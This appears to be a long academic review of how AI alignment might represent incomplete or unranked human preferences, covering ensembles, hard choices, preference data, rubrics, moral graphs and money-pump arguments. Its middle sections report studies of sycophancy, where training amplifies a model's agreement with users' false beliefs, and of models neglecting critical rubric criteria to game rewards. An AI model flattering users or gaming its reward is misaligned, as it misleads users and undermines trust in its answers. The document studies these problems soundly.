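Wang suggests building the set of rewards into an AI system as an ensemble, a group of models that score the same options. Ensembles usually combine their members' outputs by voting or averaging. In Wang's version, each member has slightly different weights and the members have to be unanimous. If they all score one option higher, the system prefers it. If they all score the options equally, it is indifferent. If their scores conflict, it classifies the choice as hard.

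The idea comes from Hájek and Rabinowicz, who compare a torn person to a jury whose members each hold one permissible ranking. Wang does not test the proposal and expects it to be slower and use more resources than a single reward model.

The result depends on the range of weights in the jury. If its members weight beaches at 0.46 and 0.54, they agree that x+ beats y, so the system reports a preference that the traveller lacks. If the weights are 0.1 and 0.9, the members disagree about whether Peru beats plain Australia, so the system misses a preference that she has. Developers would have to estimate the range from people's answers or decide for themselves which trade-offs are permissible. To estimate it, they would need data from people who could decline to choose. Deciding for themselves would be a moral judgement, though a less specific one than choosing a single weight.

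A jury of this kind also makes it hard to represent indifference between options that differ. In the holiday example, two trips get equal scores at both weights only if their features are identical. If one has slightly better beaches and the other slightly better wildlife, the jury splits, however small the differences. A developer could treat tiny disagreements as indifference, but would then have to choose a threshold as well as a range of weights.

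Wang's strongest argument for building such systems concerns moral trade-offs. Suppose all experts in ethics agreed on which values an AI system should follow, and were all certain that no exact exchange rate between efficiency and fairness is correct. They would have nothing left to discover or vote on, but a system with one fixed exchange rate would still depart from their view, because it would treat as settled some choices that they all consider hard. He adds that we might distrust an agent that never found a choice hard, just as we would have doubts about Sartre's student if he had easily chosen between his mother and the Free French.

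Wang accepts the objection that people have relied on ordinary software for decades without needing it to find any choice hard. He thinks the problem becomes more serious as AI systems make a wider range of decisions with less supervision, but he doesn't think every system needs this ability. A driverless car that handed each difficult trade-off back to its passenger would be useless and possibly dangerous.

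### Chang's case against current design

Chang had already criticised AI design on similar grounds in her 2024 essay *Human in the Loop!*. On her view, a choice is hard when the reasons the world supplies run out. The values behind the options are in the same neighbourhood, but there is no exact exchange rate between them, so the options are on a par. She objects that AI design makes no room for such choices. Some advanced designs allow for uncertainty, incompleteness or indeterminacy, but she thinks these differ from parity and that hard choices need a new approach. She argues that since machines are supposed to share our values and choose for us, they should face hard choices too, and when they do, they should stop and wait for a person.

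She cites Bryce Goodman, who argued in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that hard choices limit what decision-making machines can do. His argument covers supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and reinforcement learning.

Wang agrees that current systems cannot identify hard choices but thinks neither Chang nor Goodman has shown it. Chang doesn't say which kind of AI she means, and Goodman wrote before ChatGPT. A chatbot asked about Sartre's student will probably call the choice hard and explain why, so anyone who denies that it can identify hard choices has to explain what such an answer lacks. Wang's answer is that the chatbot predicts text rather than weighing objectives of its own.

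He also objects that Chang assumes a machine aligned with our values must find the same choices hard as we do. He further objects that she defines hard choices by the reasons an agent responds to, although no existing machine responds to reasons. For example, a car's software may reliably choose a slower route over one that endangers pedestrians without recognising the danger as a reason.

Chang could answer this last complaint without claiming that machines respond to reasons. A system that advises a traveller can represent the fact that she is torn between two countries without being torn itself. It only needs an accurate model of her attitudes, which is all that a set of rewards is meant to provide.

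Her claim that incompleteness is not parity is harder to answer with the methods proposed so far. On Rabinowicz's account, whether two trips are on a par depends on which preferences are permissible, but the traveller's answers reveal only her own attitudes. A fourth button could record that she has no preference, but not whether someone else would be justified in having one. Drago and colleagues' model and Benavoli and colleagues' game can therefore represent options as unranked, but not specifically as on a par. Wang's ensemble comes closer, because he intends each member to represent a permissible way of weighing the objectives, but someone has to establish which ways are permissible.

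### Unranked, indifferent or unsure

Wang doubts that developers can collect the data these methods need. They could offer annotators separate buttons for "indifferent" and "incommensurable", but most people don't use the second concept. Annotators would also have to distinguish a real gap in their preferences from not knowing what they prefer. Developers could train a few experts to do this, but the experts' answers would not represent everyone else's values.

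But annotators may not need the concept. If the form offers only "I prefer this one", "I prefer that one" and "neither", the small-improvement test can still separate a gap from indifference. A traveller who answers "neither" to x and y, and again to x+ and y, is not indifferent between x and y. In 2006, Kfir Eliaz and Efe Ok developed a theory of how choices distinguish indifference from indecision, and in 2022 Ok and Gerelt Tserenjigmid showed how to tell the two apart when people choose partly at random.

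Benavoli and colleagues also insist on distinguishing a conflict between utilities from a "neither" that only means the difference was too small to detect. Her answers to all six comparisons of the four trips can rule out the second explanation, because no single scale with a fixed detection limit fits those answers.

For chatbot replies, the equivalent of the bonus might be correcting a small error. But developers need several questions to learn what a separate button would record in one, and they must check that the correction improves the reply.

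Ignorance is much harder to rule out. Suppose the traveller does have one correct weight for beaches, either 0.4 or 0.6, but doesn't know which. If she reports only the preferences she is sure of, she will answer all six comparisons as she would if both weights were permissible. Engineers already use methods that guard against uncertainty about the correct weights, and Wang stresses that his proposal differs because it assumes that no correct weights exist. But an ensemble with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 gives the same results under either assumption.

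Her answers after she learns more could separate the two cases. If she was only unsure, she should settle on one weight after reading about both countries or visiting them. If she knows as much as she can and still prefers neither, even with a bonus, that is evidence of a real gap. It isn't conclusive, because she may have overlooked something, and learning about a country can change what she wants instead of revealing it. Developers who have only one round of answers should treat "unranked" as a description of her present attitudes and leave its cause open.

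Annotators may also answer "neither" because a request was ambiguous or they were tired. Drago and colleagues recognise that missing information and carelessness can produce this answer, but they model only conflicts between objectives. Their method would therefore count confusion about a badly worded question as evidence of competing values.

### Tests on language models

Developers increasingly use language models instead of people to judge replies, so it matters whether the models can recognise that a ranking doesn't exist. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an open model, OSS-120B. They gave each model a description of somebody's preferences and asked questions about it. Some questions had an answer that followed from the description. For the others, the only correct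 response was that the answer could not be determined. They asked each model each type of question 30 times.

All four models did much worse on the questions without an answer, and in several settings their accuracy fell almost to zero. The gap was smallest when a model only had to notice that an item was missing from a list. It was largest for comparisons, where nothing was visibly missing and the model had to work out that the stated preferences didn't determine an answer. Some responses gave an answer but stated the assumption behind it. Counting those as correct hardly changed the gap.

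In one set of questions, the models compared bundles of items. Suppose someone ranks four items A, B, C, D from best to worst. That ranking doesn't settle whether she prefers A and D together to B and C together, since the first pair contains both her favourite and her least favourite. On almost every question of this kind, the models ranked the bundles lexically, choosing the one with the best single item, even when it contained one item and the other contained twenty. Nobody had given them this rule, and they usually didn't say that they had assumed it.

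In another test, the models received a list of comparisons and had to say whether one item ranked above another. If A is preferred to B and B to C, then A ranks above C. If no chain of comparisons connects two items in either direction, the pair is unranked. Claude and Gemini tended to rank pairs even when no chain connected them, sometimes by counting how many other items each one beat, or else they rejected the question as badly specified. GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B made the opposite mistake. They stopped searching too early and called pairs unranked when a longer chain connected them, so their good scores on unranked pairs partly reflected incomplete searches.

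Ending the question with "if known", or offering a multiple-choice answer for not having enough information, led the models to report gaps more often on some tasks. On the chain questions, the multiple-choice version helped Gemini recognise unranked pairs, but it led Claude to choose the "not enough information" answer even when the ranking was determined. Developers who add such an option for automated judges would therefore need to test it on both ranked and unranked pairs.

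The tested models were released in 2025, and newer ones may do better. The tests were also easier than the task is in practice, because the models received the relevant preferences in writing and only had to reason about them. A model judging chatbot replies has to infer what a person prefers before it can tell whether those preferences leave two replies unranked. Wang accepts that a language model could in principle learn to predict which choices people find hard, but doubts that developers could collect suitable training data.

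## Can a model learn the attitudes and reasons behind a choice?

A model could learn exactly which options a person ranks and which she leaves unranked without learning why. Suppose three people would each rather keep an old wooden boat than swap it for a new one. The first uses it for fishing and likes how it handles. The second loves it because her father built it. The third admires the workmanship. All three have the same recorded preference, but a boat that handles better should tempt only the first. If a museum offers to restore and display the old boat, the third may be the happiest to let it go.

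More comparisons could reveal the difference, but someone has to think of the right ones. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Full-Stack Alignment* that there are infinitely many comparisons to ask about. To find out whether a person values integrity, a researcher might ask about telling an unkind truth or keeping a promise under pressure, but she would only know to ask this if she already understood integrity.

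A preference may also be unfitting. People may prefer a reply because it flatters them, just as a bonus can lead annotators to choose long replies that are no better. On the fitting-attitude analysis, value depends on which preferences are fitting, but training data record only the preferences people have. Researchers often overlook the difference. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values, and finds that most do not define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in for them.

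### Flattery in the data

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with users when it should not. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports that in earlier work on HH-RLHF, a set of comparisons collected by the AI company Anthropic, agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people preferred. Both people and preference models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic reply over a correct one.

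But agreeing with a user is often right, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated valid claims from invalid ones. They had a language model judge whether the user's claim was valid and how strongly each reply agreed with it, in 41,783 examples from three datasets. The model's judgements matched those of the majority of human labellers on 92 per cent of 299 test examples. The table shows how often the preferred reply was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

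| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The preference for agreement is modest overall, and much of it appears where agreement is appropriate. The last row is the best evidence of unfitting preferences. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies, people strongly favoured agreement with moral claims that the grader judged invalid. Community Alignment's annotators, from five countries, slightly favoured the less agreeable reply. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Chatbot Arena voters may pick the reply they like, while Community Alignment annotators may have had values more explicitly in mind. The datasets also differ in their users and questions, so the comparison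 cannot confirm their explanation.

Even when people's preferences are fitting, a reward model trained only on their choices may learn the wrong lesson. People may prefer agreement with a true claim because the claim is true, but the model may learn that agreement is good in general. *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) proposes a related explanation, in which people's dissatisfaction with errors and their dissatisfaction with social discomfort are mixed together in the same reward.

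Training can then magnify a small bias. Suppose 55 per cent of raters prefer a reply that endorses a user's false belief to one that corrects it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the endorsing reply scores 0.2 higher. If the first-stage model endorses the belief 30 per cent of the time and the penalty β is 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of endorsement by exp(2), or about 7.4, and so endorses the belief 76 per cent of the time.

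In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when training makes a model more sycophantic. Weak training does so when endorsing replies score higher on average than correcting ones. Strong training can do so even when correcting replies score higher on average, if a few endorsing replies score very high. In their experiments, such gaps in reward were common and changed the model's behaviour in every configuration tested.

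Their remedy is to penalize agreement, which stops sycophancy from rising while changing the trained policy as little as possible. But they count agreement as sycophantic only when the user's belief is false, so someone has to judge which beliefs are false. The recorded preferences don't contain that information.

### Which of a person's values should a system learn?

Butlin, in *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, distinguishes several ways in which people treat things as valuable. They make choices, and they have evaluative attitudes, such as desires, beliefs about what is good, intentions and comparative judgements. Their brains may also assign values to actions and outcomes without their awareness, as a reinforcement learning algorithm does. They are disposed to take pleasure in things, and they may have reward functions, which Butlin defines as innate dispositions to treat certain stimuli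 as valuable when learning what to value.

A person's choices, desires and beliefs about what is good for her can conflict. A smoker who is trying to quit may buy cigarettes, want one badly, and believe that smoking is bad for her. A system that learned from her purchases would offer her more cigarettes, while one that learned from her beliefs would help her quit.

Butlin proposes that, among these targets, a set of someone's values is a good one only if a life that scored highly by it would be good for her. He applies this test mainly to innate reward functions. Food, sex and some kinds of company are rewarding from the start, whereas people have to learn to value books, sports and particular friends. A life that scored highly by innate rewards would probably include good relationships and little physical suffering. It might lack knowledge and achievement, although some researchers think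 that progress in learning is itself rewarding.

Butlin also gives reasons for pessimism. Organisms generate their own reward signals, so direct brain stimulation might produce a highly rewarding life that few people would call good. Humans may have several reward functions, or none. These doubts concern signals in the brain, which RLHF doesn't measure.

Evaluative beliefs are closest to the idea of fit, because a belief that something is good can be mistaken, and a person can revise it when she hears a better reason. But they are still beliefs she happens to hold. Butlin's test is narrower than fittingness, since it covers only what is good for the person herself. It can be fitting for her to admire a stranger's courage even if she gains nothing from it.

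### From preferences to roles

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from values and reasons. "Preferable" is a thin concept, because it conveys almost nothing about an option except that it ranks higher. Thick concepts, such as honesty, beauty and health, describe a thing as well as evaluate it. A system that learned only someone's preferences would have little basis for predicting what they would endorse in a new situation.

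One proposal is to model decisions in three stages: evaluate, commensurate, then decide. A traveller might first judge each trip separately for adventure, rest and cost. She then weighs these judgements against one another as far as she can, which may leave some trips unranked, and finally chooses. The model keeps her separate judgements and can record why she made a particular trade-off.

The first stage is harder than listing an option's features. Judging whether a research paper is novel requires comparing it with earlier work, and judging whether an action was helpful requires estimating what the other person was trying to do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that language models could roughly capture such concepts within a more structured model of human decisions. They propose this as a research direction and do not test it.

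Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think that a system should aim to meet the standards suited to its role rather than to satisfy preferences. If most users tell developers that they would enjoy a chatbot that generates copyrighted stories, that doesn't settle whether the chatbot should generate them. When annotators judge replies for helpfulness or truthfulness, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat their choices as evidence about those standards.

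The relevant standard for a general chatbot is the ideal of a good assistant. A good assistant doesn't claim to be certain what a user wants, or pretend to know which option is better when she faces a hard choice. It lets her values develop without manipulating them, and it may refuse to harm others for her. By this standard, a flattering reply can be bad even if the user prefers it.

Wang objects that the norms of a role can leave options unranked too. Suppose a patient asks a medical assistant about a poor prognosis. The assistant should be candid and compassionate, and several replies may balance these aims differently without any one being best. The advice about hard choices doesn't solve this problem, because it concerns the user's options, while the assistant must choose among its own replies.

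Wang is right that norms don't guarantee a complete ranking, but preferences don't either. Norms can still rule out replies that people might prefer, such as a comforting lie about the prognosis. Wang also worries that alternatives to preference data depend more on experts and are therefore less democratic. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate its norms, which would address his concern if it were practical.

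### Approving one answer at a time

A comparison doesn't show whether either option is good. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in *KTO* (2024), instead uses approval or disapproval of single answers. Each training record contains a prompt, an answer and a label of "desirable" or "undesirable".

The score enters in the training formula. As *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) sets it out, an answer A gets the number

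r(A) = log(π(A)/π_ref(A)),

which measures how much more likely training has made the answer. The formula compares r with a reference point z, an estimate of how far the policy has moved from the first-stage model on average. The value of a labelled answer is then

- λ_D σ(k(r(A) − z)) if it is desirable,
- λ_U σ(k(z − r(A))) if it is undesirable.

Training is meant to raise these values. The number k controls how sharply they change with r. The weights λ_D and λ_U can differ because Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory holds that people respond differently to gains and losses. If training has doubled an answer's probability, r is 0.69. When z is 0.2 and k and both weights are 1, the answer's value is then 0.62 if people approved of it and 0.38 if they did not.

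Unlike a comparison, labels can record that both options are bad, but they don't rank two answers with the same label. If the traveller approves of all four trips, her labels don't even show that she prefers the versions with a bonus. Training still assigns each trip its own r, which can introduce a ranking that her labels don't support. Approval also doesn't identify an attitude, since a person may approve of an answer because she is grateful, amused or flattered.

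The main test in *KTO* does not show whether approval adds anything to comparisons, because its labels came from comparisons. Each preferred answer counted as desirable and each rejected one as undesirable. *KTO* itself calls this assumption naive, and it treats the less bad of two terrible answers as good. *KTO* reports that the method still did as well as DPO or better at every model size, with GPT-4 as the judge, which shows that a model can learn well from this coarser information. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) applies KTO to computer code, but whether a program works is much easier to establish than whether advice merits approval.

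### Written principles and rubrics

In Constitutional AI, developers write principles in ordinary language. A model criticises and revises its own answers using those principles, and developers train it on the revisions. Wang argues that training still settles the trade-offs between the principles through a single combined reward.

Edelman and colleagues object that such text has too little structure to guide reasoning reliably. Suppose a chatbot's principles require it to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. It could give the answers to help the student pass, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the concepts without giving the answers. The principle alone doesn't settle which response is helpful. When developers asked the public for principles, they received suggestions as vague as "The AI should be fun".

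A rubric is more specific, listing criteria for a good answer to a particular prompt and usually giving each one a weight. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes two ways to turn a rubric into a reward. A language model can check each criterion separately, with a formula combining the results, or read the whole rubric and give the answer one score. According to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), the standard formula adds up the weights of the criteria that the answer meets, subtracts penalties, and divides by the total positive weight.

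Suppose a user wants help with an essay that contains a serious factual error:

| Criterion | Weight | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the error | 5 | yes | no |
| Improves the structure | 3 | no | yes |
| Encourages the writer | 2 | no | yes |
| Reward | | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The checks show that only reply A corrected the error, but both replies get the same reward. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) identifies this loss of information as a general problem with adding up points. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* adds that a model can learn to neglect a critical criterion and make up the lost reward on easier ones.

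Developers can reduce this problem by requiring all the criteria in a group to be met, so that success on one cannot offset failure on another. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training safer AI agents, gives a penalty score to a whole category of the rubric if the agent breaks a strict rule in it. But its developers chose the category weights by comparing experimental results, and weights that work well in training need not reflect how much one value should count against another. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes that rubrics can also produce a list of scores or a preference instead of a single number.

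Yazdani and colleagues replace the fixed points with a statistical model that treats the pattern of passed and failed criteria as evidence of an answer's quality. A four-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way scored an average of 1.7 points higher on four sets of criteria than with a standard training method. On harder medical and scientific criteria, the gain was 2.8 to 5.6 points. But the method assumes that all the criteria are signs of one underlying quality. That may be reasonable for a medical answer's accuracy, but pluralists deny that honesty and kindness can be reduced to a single quality.

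Rubrics can also encourage flattery. If a rubric asks for supportiveness, for example, an automated judge may reward agreement instead. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values from a set of 3,602, including empathy and supportiveness, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic replies. They trained a small Llama model with rubrics that either emphasised or suppressed these values. After 1,000 training steps, models trained with the emphasised versions agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often. Values picked at random had effects in both directions. Because the experiment used one small model and values chosen to produce the effect, it shows that the problem can occur but doesn't establish how common it is.

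### Values as ways of paying attention

Edelman and colleagues want systems to represent values in a form that distinguishes them from impulses, social pressure and slogans. A person may put her career before her relationships because she is ambitious or because other people expect it, and a record of her choices looks the same either way. Edelman and colleagues call their alternative "thick models of value", which restrict what can count as a value without deciding which values people should hold.

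Their most developed example is Moral Graph Elicitation, from *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). A language model interviews people about how ChatGPT should respond to difficult requests, such as one from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to when choosing a response. Some people first said the chatbot should tell her not to do it because of the Bible. On reflection, they looked for ways to connect the choice to her own faith, or for opportunities to consult more experienced mentors. The interview records such considerations on a "values card".

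Participants then judge whether moving from one value to another would make a person wiser in that situation. The resulting moral graph stores each judgement as a context and two cards, with the second judged wiser than the first. An algorithm uses the graph to pick the group's wisest values.

This method addresses both gaps more directly than approval or comparisons do. The three boat owners would probably produce different cards, and people answering the question about wisdom have to assess their values as well as report them. But their answers are still their actual judgements, and a majority can be wrong about what is wise. The graph also ranks values rather than replies. If no chain of judgements connects two values, they are unranked unless the algorithm that picks the winners imposes a ranking.

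In a test with a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win. This is encouraging for a method of collective decision-making, but it does not show that a chatbot would give better replies. The method does not cover using the winning values to write or select replies, and that step could reintroduce a score if a judge had to rate how well each reply served those values. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations.

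### Berlin's challenge

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that neither utilities nor written principles can settle conflicts of value. He relies on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that liberty, equality, mercy and other basic values often have no common measure. A utility function ranks all outcomes in a single order, so he concludes that none can fully represent human values.

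He thinks that keeping several objectives separate only postpones the problem. Suppose a system that moderates online posts has to balance free expression, safety, cultural sensitivity and accuracy. When it decides whether to remove a post, it must weight these values implicitly, choose between them arbitrarily or ask a person. Written principles have the same problem. An instruction to be helpful and harmless doesn't determine which aim should take priority when they conflict.

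Spizzirri concludes too quickly that options without a common measure have no order. Chang's example of the apple pie and the lifetime achievement shows that people can rank some options without any unit for comparing them. One option can also be better even if choosing it involves a real loss. A doctor who breaks a patient's confidence to save a life gives up something valuable, but she may still make the better choice. To rule out a complete ranking, Spizzirri needs the further claim that some options are unranked even when we consider everything relevant.

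If he is right about that, a principle that leaves the conflict open may represent people's values more accurately than one that settles it. Spizzirri says that a system that breaks ties arbitrarily can no longer be called aligned. Wang thinks, more plausibly, that an arbitrary pick is entirely appropriate between Lisbon and Barcelona, but often not in a choice as serious as the one Sartre's student faced.

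Principles can also settle more conflicts than Spizzirri's example suggests, because developers can write priorities into them. For example, a rule against helping anyone build a bomb, however useful the help might be, settles many cases. Spizzirri answers that rules for resolving conflicts are themselves values, and people can disagree about them in the same way. So a priority rule may not be uniquely correct, but it still gives a definite answer.

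His objection to hidden weightings is stronger. When two written principles conflict, training may lead a model to favour one without its designers knowing how much weight each received. The weights in a rubric are visible, so people can dispute them. Spizzirri accepts fixed specifications for limited, closely monitored tools, and he doesn't claim to have proved that every fixed specification must fail. He prefers systems whose values keep developing through interaction with people, but leaves open whether anyone can build them.

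## Can an agent be trained and act without a complete ranking?

An agent may have to choose between options it doesn't rank. Suppose a booking agent has the traveller's preferences over the four trips and holds x+, Australia with the bonus. Someone offers to swap it for y, South Africa without the bonus. The agent doesn't rank the two trips, so its preferences don't rule out the swap. Someone then offers to swap y for x, Australia without the bonus. The agent doesn't rank these two either, so it may accept again. If it accepts both swaps, it ends up with x, although it prefers x+ and could have kept it.

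Philosophers call such a sequence a money pump. An agent with a complete and transitive ranking could not lose this way. It would accept both swaps only if it ranked y at least as high as x+ and x at least as high as y, so it would have to rank x at least as high as x+. Some philosophers conclude that rational preferences must be complete.

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) defends this conclusion but concedes that the simple pump is a poor way to exploit anyone. The agent may refuse the second swap, and then the trader has only exchanged South Africa for Australia. He still thinks an agent that accepts both swaps is irrational, because it has knowingly paid for something it could have kept for free. He thinks the mistake is the first swap, because by the second, x+ is gone and the agent doesn't prefer y to x.

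Rabinowicz has suggested that making both swaps could be irrational even if neither swap is irrational on its own. Someone drawn to South Africa would make the first swap and someone drawn to Australia would make the second, but both prefer x+ to x. Gustafsson answers that an agent can only make one choice at a time, so a rule against making both swaps can't guide the agent unless it rules out a particular choice.

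### A pump that forces the loss

If the first swap is a mistake, the agent needs a precautionary rule. Roughly, it should not give up an option if doing so might leave it with something worse and cannot leave it with anything it prefers. An agent that follows this rule keeps x+ in the simple pump, but Gustafsson shows that it loses in a longer one.

Suppose the agent again holds x+, and there is also a trip to Australia with a bonus of only 50 dollars. The agent ranks this trip between x+ and x but does not rank it against either South African trip. It receives up to four offers and knows about all of them in advance. Accepting an offer ends the sequence.

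| Offer | If it accepts | If it declines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Australia with 50 dollars | offer 2 |
| 2 | Australia with no bonus (x) | offer 3 |
| 3 | South Africa with 100 dollars (y+) | offer 4 |
| 4 | South Africa with no bonus (y) | keeps Australia with 100 dollars (x+) |

The agent works out what to do by starting from the end:

- At offer 4, it may choose either y or x+, because they are unranked.
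- At offer 3, declining might leave it with y, which is worse than y+, and could not leave it with anything it prefers to y+. The precautionary rule therefore tells it to accept.
- At offer 2, the choice is in effect between x and y+, so it may choose either.
- At offer 1, declining might leave it with x, which is worse than Australia with 50 dollars, and could not leave it with anything it prefers. It therefore accepts.

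The agent has lost 50 dollars, although it could have declined every offer and kept x+. Gustafsson adds that a trader could repeat the scheme until the losses were ruinous.

His argument doesn't depend on anyone being likely to make these offers, because he thinks the rationality of preferences should not depend on which situations a person happens to meet. He also denies that completeness is too demanding for limited minds. An agent only needs a way to rank two options when it compares them. It doesn't need to store a ranking of every pair, just as a calculator doesn't store every sum.

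### Remembering what was turned down

The philosopher Elliott Thornley replies in *There are no coherence theorems* that the conclusions of money-pump arguments are not theorems. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem states what follows if preferences satisfy certain axioms, but an argument that agents must satisfy those axioms needs further assumptions, which may be false. He also distinguishes the claim that agents ought to have complete preferences from the claim, common in AI safety, that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will have them.

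Thornley's own proposal is that the agent never take an option worse than one it has already turned down. In the simple pump, an agent that gives up x+ for y must then refuse x. In the longer pump, an agent that declines y+ at offer 3 must also decline y at offer 4, so it keeps x+. Declining offer 1 can now lead only to x+ or y+, and neither is worse than Australia with 50 dollars, so the precautionary rule no longer requires the agent to accept the loss.

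Gustafsson considers a similar policy, in which an agent follows its plan unless it prefers to deviate. He agrees that this policy would block his argument if rationality required it, but he doubts that it does. At offer 4, y+ is no longer available, so he sees no reason why the agent's having turned it down should count against y. He also thinks the agent needs to take precautions even if it is certain it will decline y.

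This objection is reasonable against treating Thornley's rule as a requirement of rationality, but it is much weaker as a prediction about artificial agents. If designers build an agent that reliably follows the rule, it never ends either pump with a trip worse than the x+ it started with, and it never has to act against a preference to avoid this. It would be odd for such an agent to pay 50 dollars to avoid a mistake it was certain not to make.

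The rule has drawbacks, though. The agent has to remember what it has turned down, although it can forget any rejected option that is worse than another rejected option. Its choices also depend on its past: an agent that gave up x+ for y must refuse to swap y for x, but an agent that started with y may accept. Surprises can also leave the agent with no permitted option. If the airline cancels the South African trip and the agent must choose between x and staying at home, both may be worse than the x+ it gave up, so designers would have to add an exception.

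### Do gaps lead to dominated plans?

John Wentworth once described an agent that keeps whichever pizza it already has, anchovy or mushroom, and he saw nothing wrong with this. In *Why Not Subagents?*, he and David Lorell argue instead that incomplete preferences do imply a dominated strategy, meaning that the agent prefers another strategy that was available to it.

Always keeping what one has can leave an agent with worse prospects. Suppose a coin toss gives the traveller either trip x or trip y. If she gets x, someone offers to swap it for y+, which is y with a bonus. If she gets y, someone offers to swap it for x+. She has no ranking between the two trips in either swap. If she always keeps what she has, she gets an even chance of x or y. If she always swaps, she gets an even chance of x+ or y+, which she prefers. The loss comes from her habit of keeping what she has rather than from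 the gap in her preferences, because she can avoid it by planning to swap in both cases, and she never has to act against a preference to carry out the plan.

Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* presents theorems intended to show that agents with incomplete preferences need not follow dominated strategies. If the theorems hold, Wentworth and Lorell are wrong about incomplete preferences in general, though they are right about some ways of acting on them.

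Critics worry that such protection leads to trammelling, in which the agent's earlier choices restrict its later ones until it behaves as though it had a complete ranking. One commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objects that Petersen's proposal only moves the trammelling to the first step. In a related objection, Gustafsson says that if agents have to change their preferences to escape a money pump, their original preferences still seem irrational.

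The worry is partly right, because each series of choices may fit some complete ranking. An agent that swaps x+ for y and then refuses x behaves like one that ranks x+ and y equally and both above x. But an agent with the same preferences could start with y+, swap it for x and then refuse y. The first series fits only a ranking that puts y above x, and the second fits only one that puts x above y, so no single ranking fits both.

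### Gambles between unranked options

Gaps in a ranking also cause problems unrelated to trading. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two sealed envelopes gets a ticket to Australia and which gets a ticket to South Africa. Someone then adds 100 dollars to the left envelope. Whichever way the coin lands, the traveller doesn't rank the contents of the two envelopes.

Under a principle called Statewise Maximality, she therefore need not prefer the left envelope, because the right one is guaranteed not to contain anything she likes less than what is in the left. But under Stochastic Dominance she must prefer the left envelope, because it gives her the same chance of each country, plus a bonus. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* defends the second principle. Both utility functions that represented her preferences earlier also rank the left envelope higher.

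Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, identifies another problem. Negative Dominance says that if a person prefers one lottery to another, she must prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. Suppose a trip to Japan scores 2.5 on both of the traveller's utility functions. Plain Australia scores 3 and 1, and plain South Africa scores 1 and 3, so she doesn't rank Japan against either. But a gamble with an even chance of each averages 2 on both functions, so she prefers Japan to the gamble. This violates Negative Dominance because she doesn't prefer Japan to either of the gamble's possible outcomes.

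Lederman proves that Negative Dominance conflicts with the independence axiom when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough set of options. A designer who allows incomplete preferences may therefore have to give up one of these two plausible principles, even if the agent can't be exploited by a money pump.

### Rules for choosing

Standard decision theory requires complete preferences, so it provides no guidance for people who lack them. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, think this is a good reason to revise the theory, because incomplete preferences are common in ordinary life. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, conclude that gaps in preferences like those in the small-improvement argument need not threaten the possibility of rational choice.

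Several rules would let the booking agent act on the traveller's preferences. It could pick any option that no other option beats, choose at random among those options, or ask her. It could also accept any trip that is good enough.

| Rule | Offered all four trips | Holding x+, then offered y, then x |
|---|---|---|
| Pick anything unbeaten | x+ or y+ | may end with x+, y or x |
| Choose at random | x+ or y+, half the time each | x+ 50%, y 25%, x 25% |
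| Ask the traveller | she chooses x+ or y+ | depends on her answers |
| Accept anything good enough | any trip that passes | may end with x if x passes |

In the random case, the agent accepts each swap half the time and stops if it refuses the first, so it ends up with the worse Australian trip, x, a quarter of the time. If it also follows Thornley's rule, it never accepts x, and ends with x+ half the time and y half the time. The first two rules therefore work well for a single choice, but in a series of choices the agent also needs a memory of the earlier ones.

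The last rule requires someone to decide what counts as good enough. With beaches weighted at either 0.4 or 0.6, the two trips with a bonus score at least 5.0 under both weights, and the two plain trips score at least 4.8. A threshold of 4.5 accepts all four trips, so the agent might book x when x+ was available. A threshold of 5 accepts only the trips with a bonus, and a threshold of 5.3 accepts none. The rule is most useful when searching takes a lot of effort, because the agent can stop at the first trip that passes. If the agent already has all the options, it can first remove any that another option beats.

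Asking the traveller respects her authority over her own holiday, but she may be no more able to rank x+ and y+ than the agent is. If the agent records her answer as a preference, it repeats the mistake Benavoli and colleagues warn about. It should record only that she chose one trip when she had to choose. Wang thinks it makes more sense to worry about hard choices where agents don't have to act very often or very fast. That includes booking a holiday but not automated trading.

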